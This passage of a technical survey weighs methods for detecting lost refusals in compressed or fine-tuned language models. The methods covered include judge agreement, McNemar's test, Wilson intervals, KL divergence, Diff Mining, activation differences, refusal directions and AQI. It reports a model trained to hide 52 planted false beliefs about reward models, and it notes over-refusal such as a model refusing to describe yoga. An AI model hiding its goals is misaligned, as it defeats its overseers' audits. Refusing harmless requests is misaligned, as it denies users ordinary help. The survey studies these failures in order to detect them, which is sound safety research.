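| WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 (Xu and colleagues) | 93.0% | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 12B and Claude Sonnet 4 (Kadadekar) | 89.9% | 0.873 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and human experts, on safety (Janiak and colleagues) | 98.4% | not given |

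Kadadekar's two judges have the lowest agreement in the table (89.9%) but the second-highest kappa (0.873). With only two possible labels, that level of agreement can't give a kappa above about 0.80. The calculation probably pooled several tasks, each with its own pair of labels (refusal or compliance, truthful or untruthful, biased or unbiased). Even judges labelling at random would never call a truthfulness answer "biased", so pooling lowers the agreement expected by chance to about 20% and raises kappa. For refusals alone, the judges agreed on 91.1%, which allows a kappa of at most 0.82. For truthfulness, they agreed on 73.8%, and the limit is about 0.51. The 0.873 therefore overstates how well they agree on either task.

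Janiak and colleagues' 98.4% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the answers were unsafe. If nearly all were safe, a very lax judge could have done almost as well.

### Coverage and false failures

Even a good kappa doesn't show which way a judge errs. *Are Aligned Large Language Models Still Misaligned?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) uses two rates for automated checks. Coverage is the share of misaligned answers that at least one check flags. The false-failure rate is the share of aligned answers that at least one check flags. If we treat compliance as the failure, WildGuard flagged 62 of the 68 failures among the 200 answers, for a coverage of 91%, and 6 of the other 132 answers, for a false-failure rate of 4.5%.

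A false-failure rate of 4.5% is a serious problem when real failures are rare. If a model complied with 1% of harmful requests and WildGuard made mistakes at these rates, the measured compliance rate would be about 5.4%, so people should read the flagged answers.

Adding checks catches more bad answers but also wrongly flags more good ones, because a flag from any one check is enough. Three independent checks that each catch 70% of bad answers and wrongly flag 10% of good ones would together catch 97% and wrongly flag 27%.

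Mis-Align Bench, a benchmark by Naseem and colleagues, requires an answer to be acceptable on safety, values and culture at once. On its safety subset, they report 97.6% coverage and a 56.1% false-failure rate for a model fine-tuned for safety, compared with 84.8% and 15.8% for the general-purpose model it came from. In a batch of 1,000 answers of which 50 were bad, checks with the fine-tuned model's rates would flag 49 bad answers and 533 good ones. Checks with the general-purpose model's rates would flag 42 bad answers and 150 good ones, but a team comparing only coverage would choose the fine-tuned model.

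These figures are more useful for illustrating the trade-off than for measuring the models. The reference labels come from another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and no person checked them. The paper also defines an alignment score as the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false-failure rate. The printed formula omits a factor of 2, and the paper gives the safety model a score of 63.4%, but the harmonic mean is 60.6%.

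### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

Once every answer has a label, the team can count how many changed. In this invented example, it has sent 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless lookalikes to both models:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Both models refused | 170 | 6 |
| Only the original refused | 14 | 4 |
| Only the compressed model refused | 3 | 18 |
| Neither refused | 13 | 172 |

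Of 200 harmful requests, the original model refused 184 (92%) and the compressed model refused 173 (86.5%), a fall of 5.5 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could easily produce this fall, using only the 17 requests on which the models differed. The compressed model answered 14 that the original refused, and refused 3 that the original answered. If compression had no tendency to weaken or strengthen refusals, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation.

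The team also needs to know how large the fall could be. With b refusals lost, c gained and n requests in all, the standard error of the difference is approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error comes to 2.0 points, so a 95% interval for the fall runs from about 1.5 to 9.5 points. If the team had treated the results as coming from two separate sets of requests, the standard error would be 3.1 points and the interval would run from −0.5 to 11.5, so the team could not have ruled out that nothing had changed. Pairing narrows the interval because some requests are easier to refuse than others, and both models faced the same ones.

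On the harmless prompts, over-refusal rose from 5% to 12%. The interval for the rise is about 2.5 to 11.5 points, and a split as uneven as 18 to 4 would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. The compressed model in this example has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which a single test of its general willingness to refuse could have missed.

McNemar's test detects only a net change. With its 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 50 refusals on AdvBench and gained 44, so 94 answers changed, but the test gives a p-value of about 0.6 because the losses and gains nearly cancel. The team should therefore also report the conditional flip rate, which is 14/184, or 7.6%, in the invented example. If the team tests at a temperature above 0, it should also run the original model twice, because some answers will change between runs even without compression.

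### What no failures can establish

Suppose the compressed model refuses all of 100 harmful requests. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. Xu and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which works even for very low rates. For an observed rate p̂ in n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) ) / (1 + z²/n)

When p̂ is zero, the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For 100 trials, that is 3.84/103.84, or about 3.7%. A model that failed 3.7% of the time would pass 100 trials in a row about once in 43 attempts. The familiar interval p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) would run from zero to zero here, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never fails.

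When a category has few prompts, the true failure rate could be much higher even if the model never fails in testing. Only 19 of the prompts that Xu and colleagues wrote themselves were direct harmful requests, and a model that refused all 19 could still have a failure rate as high as 17%. Lowering that upper bound to 0.1% would take about 3,840 trials without a failure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and recommends robust probabilistic metrics. Reporting an interval is an easy way to start.

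The interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling the requests. It is calculated as if they were a random sample of the requests that matter, so a list with many rewordings of one request provides less evidence than its length suggests. It also doesn't account for a judge's mistakes, an attacker who keeps looking for a weakness, or a model that recognises the test.

### When a safety benchmark measures capability

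A test can examine behaviour directly and still measure the wrong thing. In one question from the bias benchmark BBQ, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong. The correct choice is that the question can't be answered. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks.

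Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, argue that many safety benchmarks have this problem. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results that varied most between models. This gave each model a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety measure, with higher safety scores always meaning better behaviour:

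| Safety measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising everyday moral considerations) | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 78.7% |
| BBQ, when the text settles the answer | 76.8% |
| HarmBench with nonsense suffixes found by a search program | −28.4% |
| HarmBench with jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| BBQ, when the text leaves the answer open | −37.3% |
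| HarmBench with jailbreaks written by another model | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy (not repeating the user's preferred answer) | −66.8% |

A developer could therefore train a larger model, get a higher TruthfulQA score and present it as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. For comparison, the correlation between pairs of their capability tests averaged 67.5%. This comparison exaggerates the problem a little, because a score combining 12 tests is less noisy than a single test's score and so tends to correlate more strongly with other tests.

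Resistance to jailbreaks, as measured with HarmBench, didn't rise with capability. These results don't show whether the same is true for plain requests like those in AdvBench. Random numbers would also have a correlation with capability near zero, so a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge.

One reply to the objection is to hold the model constant, so that a change in the safety score can't come from using a more capable model. Ren and colleagues accept that this can work but doubt that researchers will keep doing it once a benchmark becomes popular. They cite research on robustness to corrupted data, where early metrics controlled for capability and later work drifted away from them. They prefer measures designed to control for capability, such as calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that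 is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second, because it also depends on accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

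Holding the model constant is a stronger reply for the team with the compressed model than for a developer announcing a new one, because the team is already comparing two versions of the same model. But compression can remove knowledge. If TruthfulQA and school-science accuracy both fall by 6 points, lost knowledge is the likely cause. If only TruthfulQA falls, the model may have become more likely to repeat misconceptions. Users get more false answers in either case, so the drop counts against releasing the model. The school-science test mainly helps the team decide what to repair.

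Correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models the researchers include. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports that one agent-safety measure correlated with MMLU at 0.85 across nine models but only 0.16 across twenty. Ren and colleagues used 26 models. The approximate 95% interval for their TruthfulQA correlation is 0.6 to 0.9, so that result is fairly secure, but the intervals for two of their three jailbreak results include zero.

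The later study by Desai and colleagues supports the objection for some kinds of safety benchmark. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks in the same category. Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks were exceptions. OR-Bench correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal benchmarks than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. The main patterns held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

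Refusal benchmarks often agreed only weakly, so a good result on one is limited evidence about another. When two benchmarks did rank models similarly, the judge could be the reason. Rankings were more likely to be similar when both benchmarks used an LLM judge. After controlling for the judge, measuring the same concept did not predict similar rankings. A team that wants a second benchmark to confirm the first should score the second with a different kind of judge, or have people label a sample of the answers to both.

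## Comparing a changed model with its original

A refusal test covers only the requests on its list, and someone has to label every answer. If the team with the compressed model still has the original, it can also give both models the same text and compare the probabilities they assign to the next token at each position. This can reveal changes that cancel out in perplexity, which averages over the whole text.

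### Answers that change while accuracy doesn't

Suppose the original model answers 80 of 100 exam questions correctly. The compressed model gets 5 of those 80 wrong, but it also gets 5 of the other 20 right. Both models have an accuracy of 80%, although 10% of the answers have changed between right and wrong.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call these changes flips in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They quantized Llama-2 and Yi chat models in six ways and tested them on seven benchmarks. Accuracy mostly changed by 2 points or less, but as many as 13.6% of answers flipped. Only the gentlest method, which rounded the weights to 8 bits and left the activations at 16, caused almost no flips. These counts leave out questions where the two models gave different wrong answers. Including them would raise the counts on multiple-choice benchmarks by roughly 20% to 40%.

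Gains and losses nearly balance, even though a changed answer to a four-option question can go wrong in three ways but right in only one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between the model's two most probable options. On MMLU, the average margin for Llama-2-70B was 0.758 when its answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so small errors change wrong answers more easily. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

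Flips matter less if users don't notice them. GPT-4 rated Llama-2-70B's conversations at 7.43 out of 10 before compression and between 6.80 and 7.23 after each of the six methods. All six scores were lower, but they are compared with the same baseline, so a baseline that was high by chance would make every compressed version look worse. Some compressed versions of the smaller models scored higher than their originals, which the researchers attribute to noise in GPT-4's ratings. They also read the 70B model's answers and found that the 4-bit version made more mistakes and often ignored instructions.

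### KL divergence and perplexity

Counting flips requires questions with known answers, whereas KL divergence requires only text. At one position, it is

KL = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

where p(v) is the original model's probability for token v, q(v) is the changed model's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The usual report gives the average over all positions. KL divergence is zero at a position only if the two models agree exactly there, and it is never negative, so changes at different positions can't cancel out.

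In perplexity, increases in the probability of some words can cancel decreases in the probability of others. Suppose a text has two positions with two possible words at each, and the original model gives every word a probability of 0.5. The changed model gives the words that actually appear probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3125. The product of the two words' probabilities is 0.25 under either model, so both models have a perplexity of 2. The KL divergence between the models, however, is 0.22 at the first position and 0.08 at the second, for an average of 0.15.

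Dutta and colleagues compare compression to adding symmetric noise to the log-probabilities, which would leave perplexity unchanged however strong the noise. The comparison is only approximate, because a model's probabilities must add up to 1. On text sampled from the original model, the changed model's expected loss is higher by exactly the KL divergence. Wikipedia articles aren't samples from the model, but a good model's predictions should be roughly right for them, so a 3% rise in perplexity suggests a KL divergence of about 0.03. Even a divergence this small can reflect changes in a significant number of the model's word choices.

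### From divergence to changed words

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) studied this with 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed versions of 19 open models, which ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Felicio gave each version the same text as its original and counted the positions where the two models' most probable tokens differed. Counting these token flips doesn't require a right answer, unlike counting the flips in Dutta and colleagues' work.

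Total variation was the best guide to token flips. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. If the original gives two words probabilities of 0.5 each and the changed model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the total variation is 0.3. The share of flipped tokens was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05, and 95% of the versions had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore means about 4% of the model's top choices have changed.

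The number of flips grows with the square root of KL divergence, so cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the flips. This is because a small disturbance of size ε shifts the gap between the two leading words in proportion to ε but raises KL divergence in proportion to ε². Felicio found this pattern in Gemma-3 models that Google had trained to withstand quantization. Compared with ordinary quantized versions, these models had 29% to 57% of the KL divergence but 55% to 77% of the flip rate.

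The conversion also depends on the text. In Felicio's data, the ratio of the flip rate to the square root of KL divergence ranged from 0.13 to 0.565 across models and texts. A reported divergence of 0.01 could therefore mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of top choices changed. Most of this variation comes from averaging the divergence over positions before taking the square root. Suppose two texts of 100 positions both have an average divergence of 0.01. In the first, every position has a divergence of 0.01, so the average of the square roots is 0.1. In the second, 16 positions have a divergence of 0.0625 and the rest have none, so the average of the square roots is only 0.04, and the text should have far fewer flips.

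Solutions to GSM8K's mathematics problems resemble the second text, because the model is nearly certain of most tokens and a few account for most of the divergence. Wikipedia articles are closer to the first. Their median ratio was 0.46, so a divergence of 0.03 corresponds to a change in about 8% of top choices. By this rough estimate, one in every 12 or 13 word choices could have changed when Xu and colleagues measured a 3% rise in perplexity for Mistral-7B. Most of those changes are probably harmless, such as one synonym replacing another.

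Felicio also measured how often KL divergence ranks two compressed versions in the wrong order. The comparison used pairs whose flip rates differed by at least 10%:

| Versions compared | Wrong order by KL divergence | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL divergence is a good way to rank several compressed versions of one model on one text, but a team shouldn't compare its own figure with one from another report. If the team can run both models, counting token flips directly takes no more work and is easier to interpret. Total variation is most useful for reading other people's reports. Felicio tested total variation on Python code, with predictions fixed in advance, and the ratio stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models. In a later test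 on three new models, the ratio fell to 0.91 for one model on code. The study didn't test fine-tuning, which may change a model's predictions less randomly than compression does.

Averaging over a long text can hide lost refusals in KL divergence, as it does in perplexity. The team should therefore compare the models on harmful requests and report the first few tokens of the answers separately, since safety training mainly affects those tokens. If the first word changed on 50 of 500 harmful requests, the flip rate at that position would be 10%, which is easy to notice.

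### Diff Mining

A single distance between two models gives no hint of what has changed. After fine-tuning, a team may want to know which subjects or habits the model has picked up, including ones that nobody intended. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for these in the models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The method works as follows:

1. Take 1,000 passages of ordinary web text and use the first 30 tokens of each. This gives 30,000 positions.
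2. At each position, subtract the original model's logit for every token in the vocabulary from the fine-tuned model's logit for the same token.
3. Keep the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at that position.
4. Count the positions at which each token made this list.
5. Read the 100 tokens with the highest counts.

The passages can be unrelated to the training data. A model fine-tuned on cake recipes may raise the logit of "cake" slightly even in a news story. A rise of 1.5 multiplies the token's weight by about 4.5, so a probability of one in a million becomes roughly 4.5 in a million. The model would still almost never write the word there, so nobody reading its answers would notice the change. But if "cake" is among the tokens whose logits rise most at thousands of unrelated positions, a count of those tokens will reveal it.

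The hardest published test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that another group had built for auditing experiments. Its training gave it 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then taught it to hide them. Without asking the model any questions, Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. Some came up only with other reference texts:

| Reference text | Raised token | Share of positions | Related false belief about reward models |
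|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Kotlin | 14.9% | They penalise one feature of the Kotlin programming language |
| Web pages | chocolate | 12.5% | They prefer recipes that contain chocolate, however unsuitable |
| Web pages | atomic | 11.5% | They like answers that give an element's atomic number |
| Multilingual text | color | 16.8% | They prefer Spanish answers that mention a colour |
| GSM8K problems | odds | 14.5% | They have a preference about writing probabilities as odds |

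The researchers had the list of biases and could match tokens to it. An auditor without the list would see "chocolate" next to "XYZ", several digits and common words such as "for" and "in". The auditor might think to ask the model for recipes, but couldn't tell from the word alone that the model adds chocolate where it doesn't belong. Some matches are also loose, such as the one between "math" and a belief that reward models like answers to reassure users that mathematics can be difficult. The tokens are best treated as leads for about a third of the biases, which could still save an auditor a great deal of searching.

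A single list can also mix several subjects. Kocher and colleagues therefore tried grouping tokens that rise at the same positions, using non-negative matrix factorization. For a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code, one group contained mostly baking words and another mostly coding words. A third consisted largely of capitalised fragments from the headings of the training documents, so the method picks up the format of the training data as well as its subject.

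Diff Mining doesn't need the models' internal activations, but it needs complete logits from both models, which must use the same set of tokens. Many companies that offer models only through an online service don't provide complete logits. The method is also less suited to the team with the compressed model, because it uses tokens whose logits have risen to identify the subject of a change, and rounding errors have no subject. A lost refusal would more likely show up as lower logits for words such as "sorry" and "cannot". The team could look for this by reversing the subtraction and using harmful requests as the reference text, though Kocher and colleagues did not test the method this way.

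### Differences in activations

Researchers can also find out what fine-tuning taught a model by comparing its activations, instead of its outputs, with the original model's. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both models on 10,000 random texts. At each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over all the texts. They call this method the Activation Difference Lens.

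The average difference is a list of numbers, so researchers need a way to interpret it. One technique inserts it into a short prompt and records the words to which the model then assigns the highest probability. Another adds it to the model's activations as the model answers ordinary questions, which exaggerates the effects of fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues applied the second technique to a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. When they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

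To test whether these activation results were useful, Minder and colleagues gave them to GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning in 33 test models. GPT-5 could also send five prompts to each pair of models. It identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but no activation results. It earned high marks on the details for 30% of the models with the activation results and 1% without them. Other language models assigned the marks, but changing the grader made little difference.

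The researchers warn that the traces of training are unusually easy to read in these test models. Each model's training examples all concerned one narrow subject, so the model could improve its predictions by keeping that subject slightly active all the time. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, and adding one for every training example mostly removed them. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left few or no traces. A team that mixed ordinary conversations into its training data therefore can't take an absence of traces as evidence that the model learned nothing else.

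In some cases, the traces weakened partly because the model had learned less. Llama 3.2 1B's traces disappeared after a small amount of mixing, but the model also learned fewer of the false facts in the training data. In the other two models tested, the traces faded even though learning fell much less, so mixing can hide a change that is still there.

Diff Mining worked better than averaging activation differences when unrelated text was mixed into the training data. Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods on versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on false facts about baking, with up to twice as much unrelated text as baking text. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant words at every ratio and helped GPT-5 more. Its counts can pick up small rises in the probability of words that remain improbable, whereas an average activation difference has to be strong and steady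 to be readable. However, they tested only one subject and one small model. Mixing in more web text also brought unrelated words to the top of the list, many of them pornographic.

To detect small changes, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, train a separate program to break both models' activations into reusable components. Such programs are usually trained to reconstruct the activations accurately, so they use most of their components for what the two models share and miss the small changes made by fine-tuning. Kassem and colleagues reserve 80% of the components for possible differences and penalise errors in reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations. In ten narrowly trained models, some of the components they found could be used to strengthen or weaken the trained behaviour. They report that the method matches the Activation Difference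 Lens but does not surpass it. The method needs about 200 million tokens of training text, compared with 30,000 positions for Diff Mining.

### An index of refusal wording

The team with the compressed model has a narrower concern, which is whether refusals have changed. Models tend to refuse in set phrases, and Kadadekar noticed that the compressed versions that lost the most refusals also began their answers in more varied ways. The Refusal Template Stability Index combines four signs of this drift, each measured as a change from the original model:

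- the share of answers that start with the most common opening
- the share of openings that are unique
- the entropy of the openings, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over many openings
- the average length of refusals in tokens

The index is a weighted sum of the absolute change in each feature, scaled so that the smallest change in the study counts as 0 and the largest as 1. Each feature's weight is proportional to the strength of its correlation with the loss of refusals. The absolute correlation was 0.78 for unique openings, the strongest, compared with 0.66 for length and 0.56 for the most common opening. With equal weights, scaled changes of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would give an index of 0.25.

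A score below 0.10 counts as low risk, and any model with a higher score gets a full safety test. Of the 45 compressed versions in the study, 23 scored below the cutoff. The other 22 included the one near-hidden case and all nine hidden dangers, which are versions whose refusals had collapsed while quality held up. Because there were only ten such cases, the 95% Wilson interval for the detection rate extends down to 72%.

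The four features together did only slightly better than one of them. The change in unique openings alone caught nine of the ten cases and left the same number of versions in the low-risk group as all four features did. The change in the refusal rate caught only eight, which is strange because a large fall in refusals is part of the definition of a hidden danger. The study counted refusals in two ways that don't match, which may explain this result.

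The perfect result comes from the same data used to set the weights and the cutoff. Kadadekar checked it by leaving out one version at a time, recalculating the weights and scaling from the other 44, and scoring the one left out. All ten cases were still caught. But the features and cutoff stayed the same, and other versions of the same model remained in the data. Leaving out all versions of one model at a time would be a stricter test.

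The scaling makes it especially hard to reuse the cutoff elsewhere. If the share of unique openings changes by 5 points in one version, 50 points in the worst version, and not at all in the least affected one, the 5-point change scores 0.1. It would score 0.2 if the worst version had changed by only 25 points. Kadadekar therefore advises teams to recalibrate the index on their own models and software, and doesn't treat a low score as proof of safety.

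Recalibrating the index requires compressed versions for which the team has already measured the loss of refusals. The index also needs the model's answers to harmful requests, so computing it means running most of a refusal test. It saves labelling those answers, which may make it worthwhile for someone screening hundreds of versions. A team with one compressed model is better off labelling the answers.

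### Deciding whether a change is harmful

All of these methods can detect a change without showing whether it is an improvement. Felicio gives an example with two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B. On GSM8K, both had a KL divergence of 0.10 from the original and nearly the same rate of token flips, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy while the other gained 4.8. Counting right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right answer flips together also hides whether the model got better or worse. Dutta and colleagues describe flips as "only a warning" that may or may not lead to visible problems.

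Likewise, a model retrained to refuse dangerous requests more reliably would diverge sharply from its original on those requests, as intended. Diff Mining produced a long list of mathematical words for a model trained to love mathematics. A developer who wanted that character would take the list as confirmation, but would want to know where the words came from if the model had been trained as a customer-service assistant.

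The comparison can still help a team choose which answers to read. The team could take several thousand requests from its product, rank them by how far the two models' probabilities differ over the first few tokens of the answer, and have people read both models' answers to the highest-ranked requests. They should also read a random sample of the rest, because a small difference can change the answer when the original model gave two different answers nearly equal probability.

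## Reading alignment from internal activations

A model computes its activations before it picks a word. If the team with the compressed model could use these activations to measure how ready the model is to refuse, the team wouldn't have to label thousands of answers and might notice weakened refusals before they led to harmful answers. Researchers have proposed several scores for this. They compute some directly from the activations, and others by disturbing the model's internals and counting how often it still refuses.

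### Estimating a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer of the model adds to, at the formatting tokens between the user's instruction and the reply. At each layer and position they computed

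r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

This gives many candidate directions. The researchers tested each one on 32 more instructions of each kind and chose one based on how strongly it affected refusal and how little it affected anything else. To use the chosen direction r as a measure, a researcher scales it to length 1, giving r̂, and computes the projection r̂ · x of a new activation x. A high projection means x resembles the activations on harmful instructions along this direction.

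Subtracting two averages gives some direction for any two sets of prompts, so the estimate alone is weak evidence that this direction affects refusal. Stronger evidence comes from interventions on 13 models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Suppressing the activations' component along r lowered refusal rates on 100 harmful instructions, nearly all of which the models had refused before. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

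According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, later work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing. A jailbroken model can still recognise a request as harmful while answering it. Since r compares harmful with harmless prompts, it may mix the two directions, and a high projection could mean only that the model has recognised the request as harmful.

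*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of vague requests and of tasks the model can't do. Steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. A direction estimated from dangerous requests may therefore reflect a general readiness to refuse, but it doesn't describe every kind of refusal.

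### A direction can stay put while refusals disappear

Kadadekar estimated the refusal direction in original models and in their AWQ and GPTQ versions, then compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity stayed above 0.97 in every compressed version, including one whose refusal rate fell by 68 points. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, report a similarity of 0.996 between a pruned Llama-2-7B and the same model after a repair meant to restore its refusals.

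The experiments on compressed caches seem to support the opposite conclusion. Xu and colleagues found that quantization error projected 8.2 times more strongly onto the refusal direction in Qwen-2.5-7B than in Mistral-7B. At 4 bits, Qwen lost most of its refusals, far more than Mistral did.

Both results can hold because cosine similarity compares two directions, while the cache study measured how far the activations moved along one. Let μ and ν be the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and suppose compression adds the same error e to both. The direction in the compressed model is then

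r′ = (μ + e) − (ν + e) = μ − ν = r

The error cancels, and the cosine similarity is exactly 1 however large e is. But every activation's projection has changed by r̂ · e. Suppose the average projection is 6 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, and the model refuses whenever a prompt's projection exceeds 4. If r̂ · e is −3, the averages move to 3 and −3. The gap between them is still 6 and the direction hasn't changed, but the model no longer refuses a typical harmful request.

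Cosine similarity misses other damage too. It ignores length, so it would still be 1 if the gap between harmful and harmless prompts shrank to a fifth of its size. Errors that vary from prompt to prompt mostly average out of μ and ν but can still flip individual answers. Even a similarity of 0.97 still allows r to shift perpendicular to its original direction by about a quarter of its length.

The factor of 8.2 doesn't predict lost refusals either. It comes from only two models, and it falls to about 1.8 after adjusting for Qwen's larger total error.

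### Projections and other probes

Measuring the projections of the activations themselves avoids the cancellation. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) did this for ICAE, a method that condenses a prompt into a few vectors before the model reads it. The researchers trained a linear classifier to predict refusals from activations and used its weights as the refusal direction. In both models tested, harmful prompts that triggered refusals had strongly positive projections in all layers. After compression, their projections turned negative, close to those of prompts that the models answer.

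Rounding errors gave less consistent results. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* recorded projections at the point where the reply begins, with the rounding error at half, normal and double strength. In Qwen2.5-3B, the projection fell by 0.36, 0.80 and 2.16 respectively. In Llama-3.2-3B, doubling the error caused the largest change in behaviour but moved the projection in the opposite direction to the researchers' prediction. The normal 4-bit version's projection also rose by 0.11 in a setting where its behaviour didn't change, about as much as in the setting where it did. A projection can therefore change under compression without indicating how the model will behave.

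Kadadekar tried three more probes on the AWQ and GPTQ versions. The first two measured changes in the model's uncertainty about its first word and changes in how well its confidence was calibrated. Neither distinguished the hidden dangers, which were the versions whose refusals had collapsed while quality held up. The third measured rounding error in the 5% of neurons in each probed layer that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but the excess was not specific to the versions that had become dangerous.

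These null results come from very few models. The paper reports a correlation of −0.144 (p = 0.673) between cosine similarity and the index of refusal wording for 17 versions, but that p-value corresponds to 11 versions, the number of compressed ones. With 11, a correlation would have to reach about 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance. The probes failed to identify the dangerous versions, but a weaker relationship could have gone undetected.

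### The Alignment Quality Index

Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)*, look for separation instead of a direction. They reason that an aligned model should represent safe and unsafe inputs as two distinct clusters. For each example, they combine the activations of several layers into one vector, with weights trained to push the two groups apart. They then calculate two standard measures of clustering, the Xie–Beni index (XBI) and the Calinski–Harabasz index (CHI). For two clusters,

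XBI = W / (n · D²)

CHI = (n − 2) · B / W

AQI = λ · (1/XBI) + (1 − λ) · CHI

Here n is the number of examples, D is the distance between the two cluster centres, and W is the sum of the squared distances from each example to the centre of its cluster. B measures how far the centres lie from the overall average, and λ is normally 0.5. Tight clusters that lie far apart give a high score.

Borah and colleagues combine the two measures because they expect XBI to capture local compactness and CHI to capture the global layout. But when the two clusters are the same size, B equals nD²/4, so CHI is 1/XBI multiplied by (n − 2)/4 and the two measures carry the same information. With 1,000 examples, CHI is about 250 times as large as 1/XBI, so λ hardly matters unless someone rescales them first. AQI therefore amounts to a single ratio of the squared distance between the clusters to the average spread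 within them.

The main validation compares AQI with two ratings of the models' answers, one from G-Eval, in which GPT-4 applies a scoring guide, and one from another LLM judge. All scores run from 0 to 1:

| Version of Llama-2-7B-Chat | AQI | G-Eval | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
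| Fine-tuning without safety data | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| The first version, given attack prompts | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

All three scores give the same ranking, but the last row repeats the first model with different prompts, so the table covers only three models. AQI fell by more than half when only the prompts changed, although the paper calls it "prompt-invariant".

The choice of prompts raises a more serious problem. The safe prompts are MMLU questions, such as who discovered penicillin, and the unsafe ones come from collections of harmful requests and hate speech. A model could separate these by subject or style without any safety training. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that topic can create spurious clusters. Pairing harmful requests with similar harmless ones, and scoring the base model as a control, would show how much of the separation comes from topic.

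Two further results can be interpreted in more than one way. When Borah and colleagues fine-tuned the first model on ShareGPT, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, AQI fell from 0.85 to 0.68 while G-Eval fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. They interpret this as hidden damage but don't report a test that the fine-tuned model fails. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 barely changed AQI (0.84 to 0.81) but halved the G-Eval score (0.82 to 0.42). They count AQI's stability as a strength, but it's a weakness for a product that runs at 1.0, because users would receive the worse answers and AQI would barely reflect the difference.

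### Persona vectors

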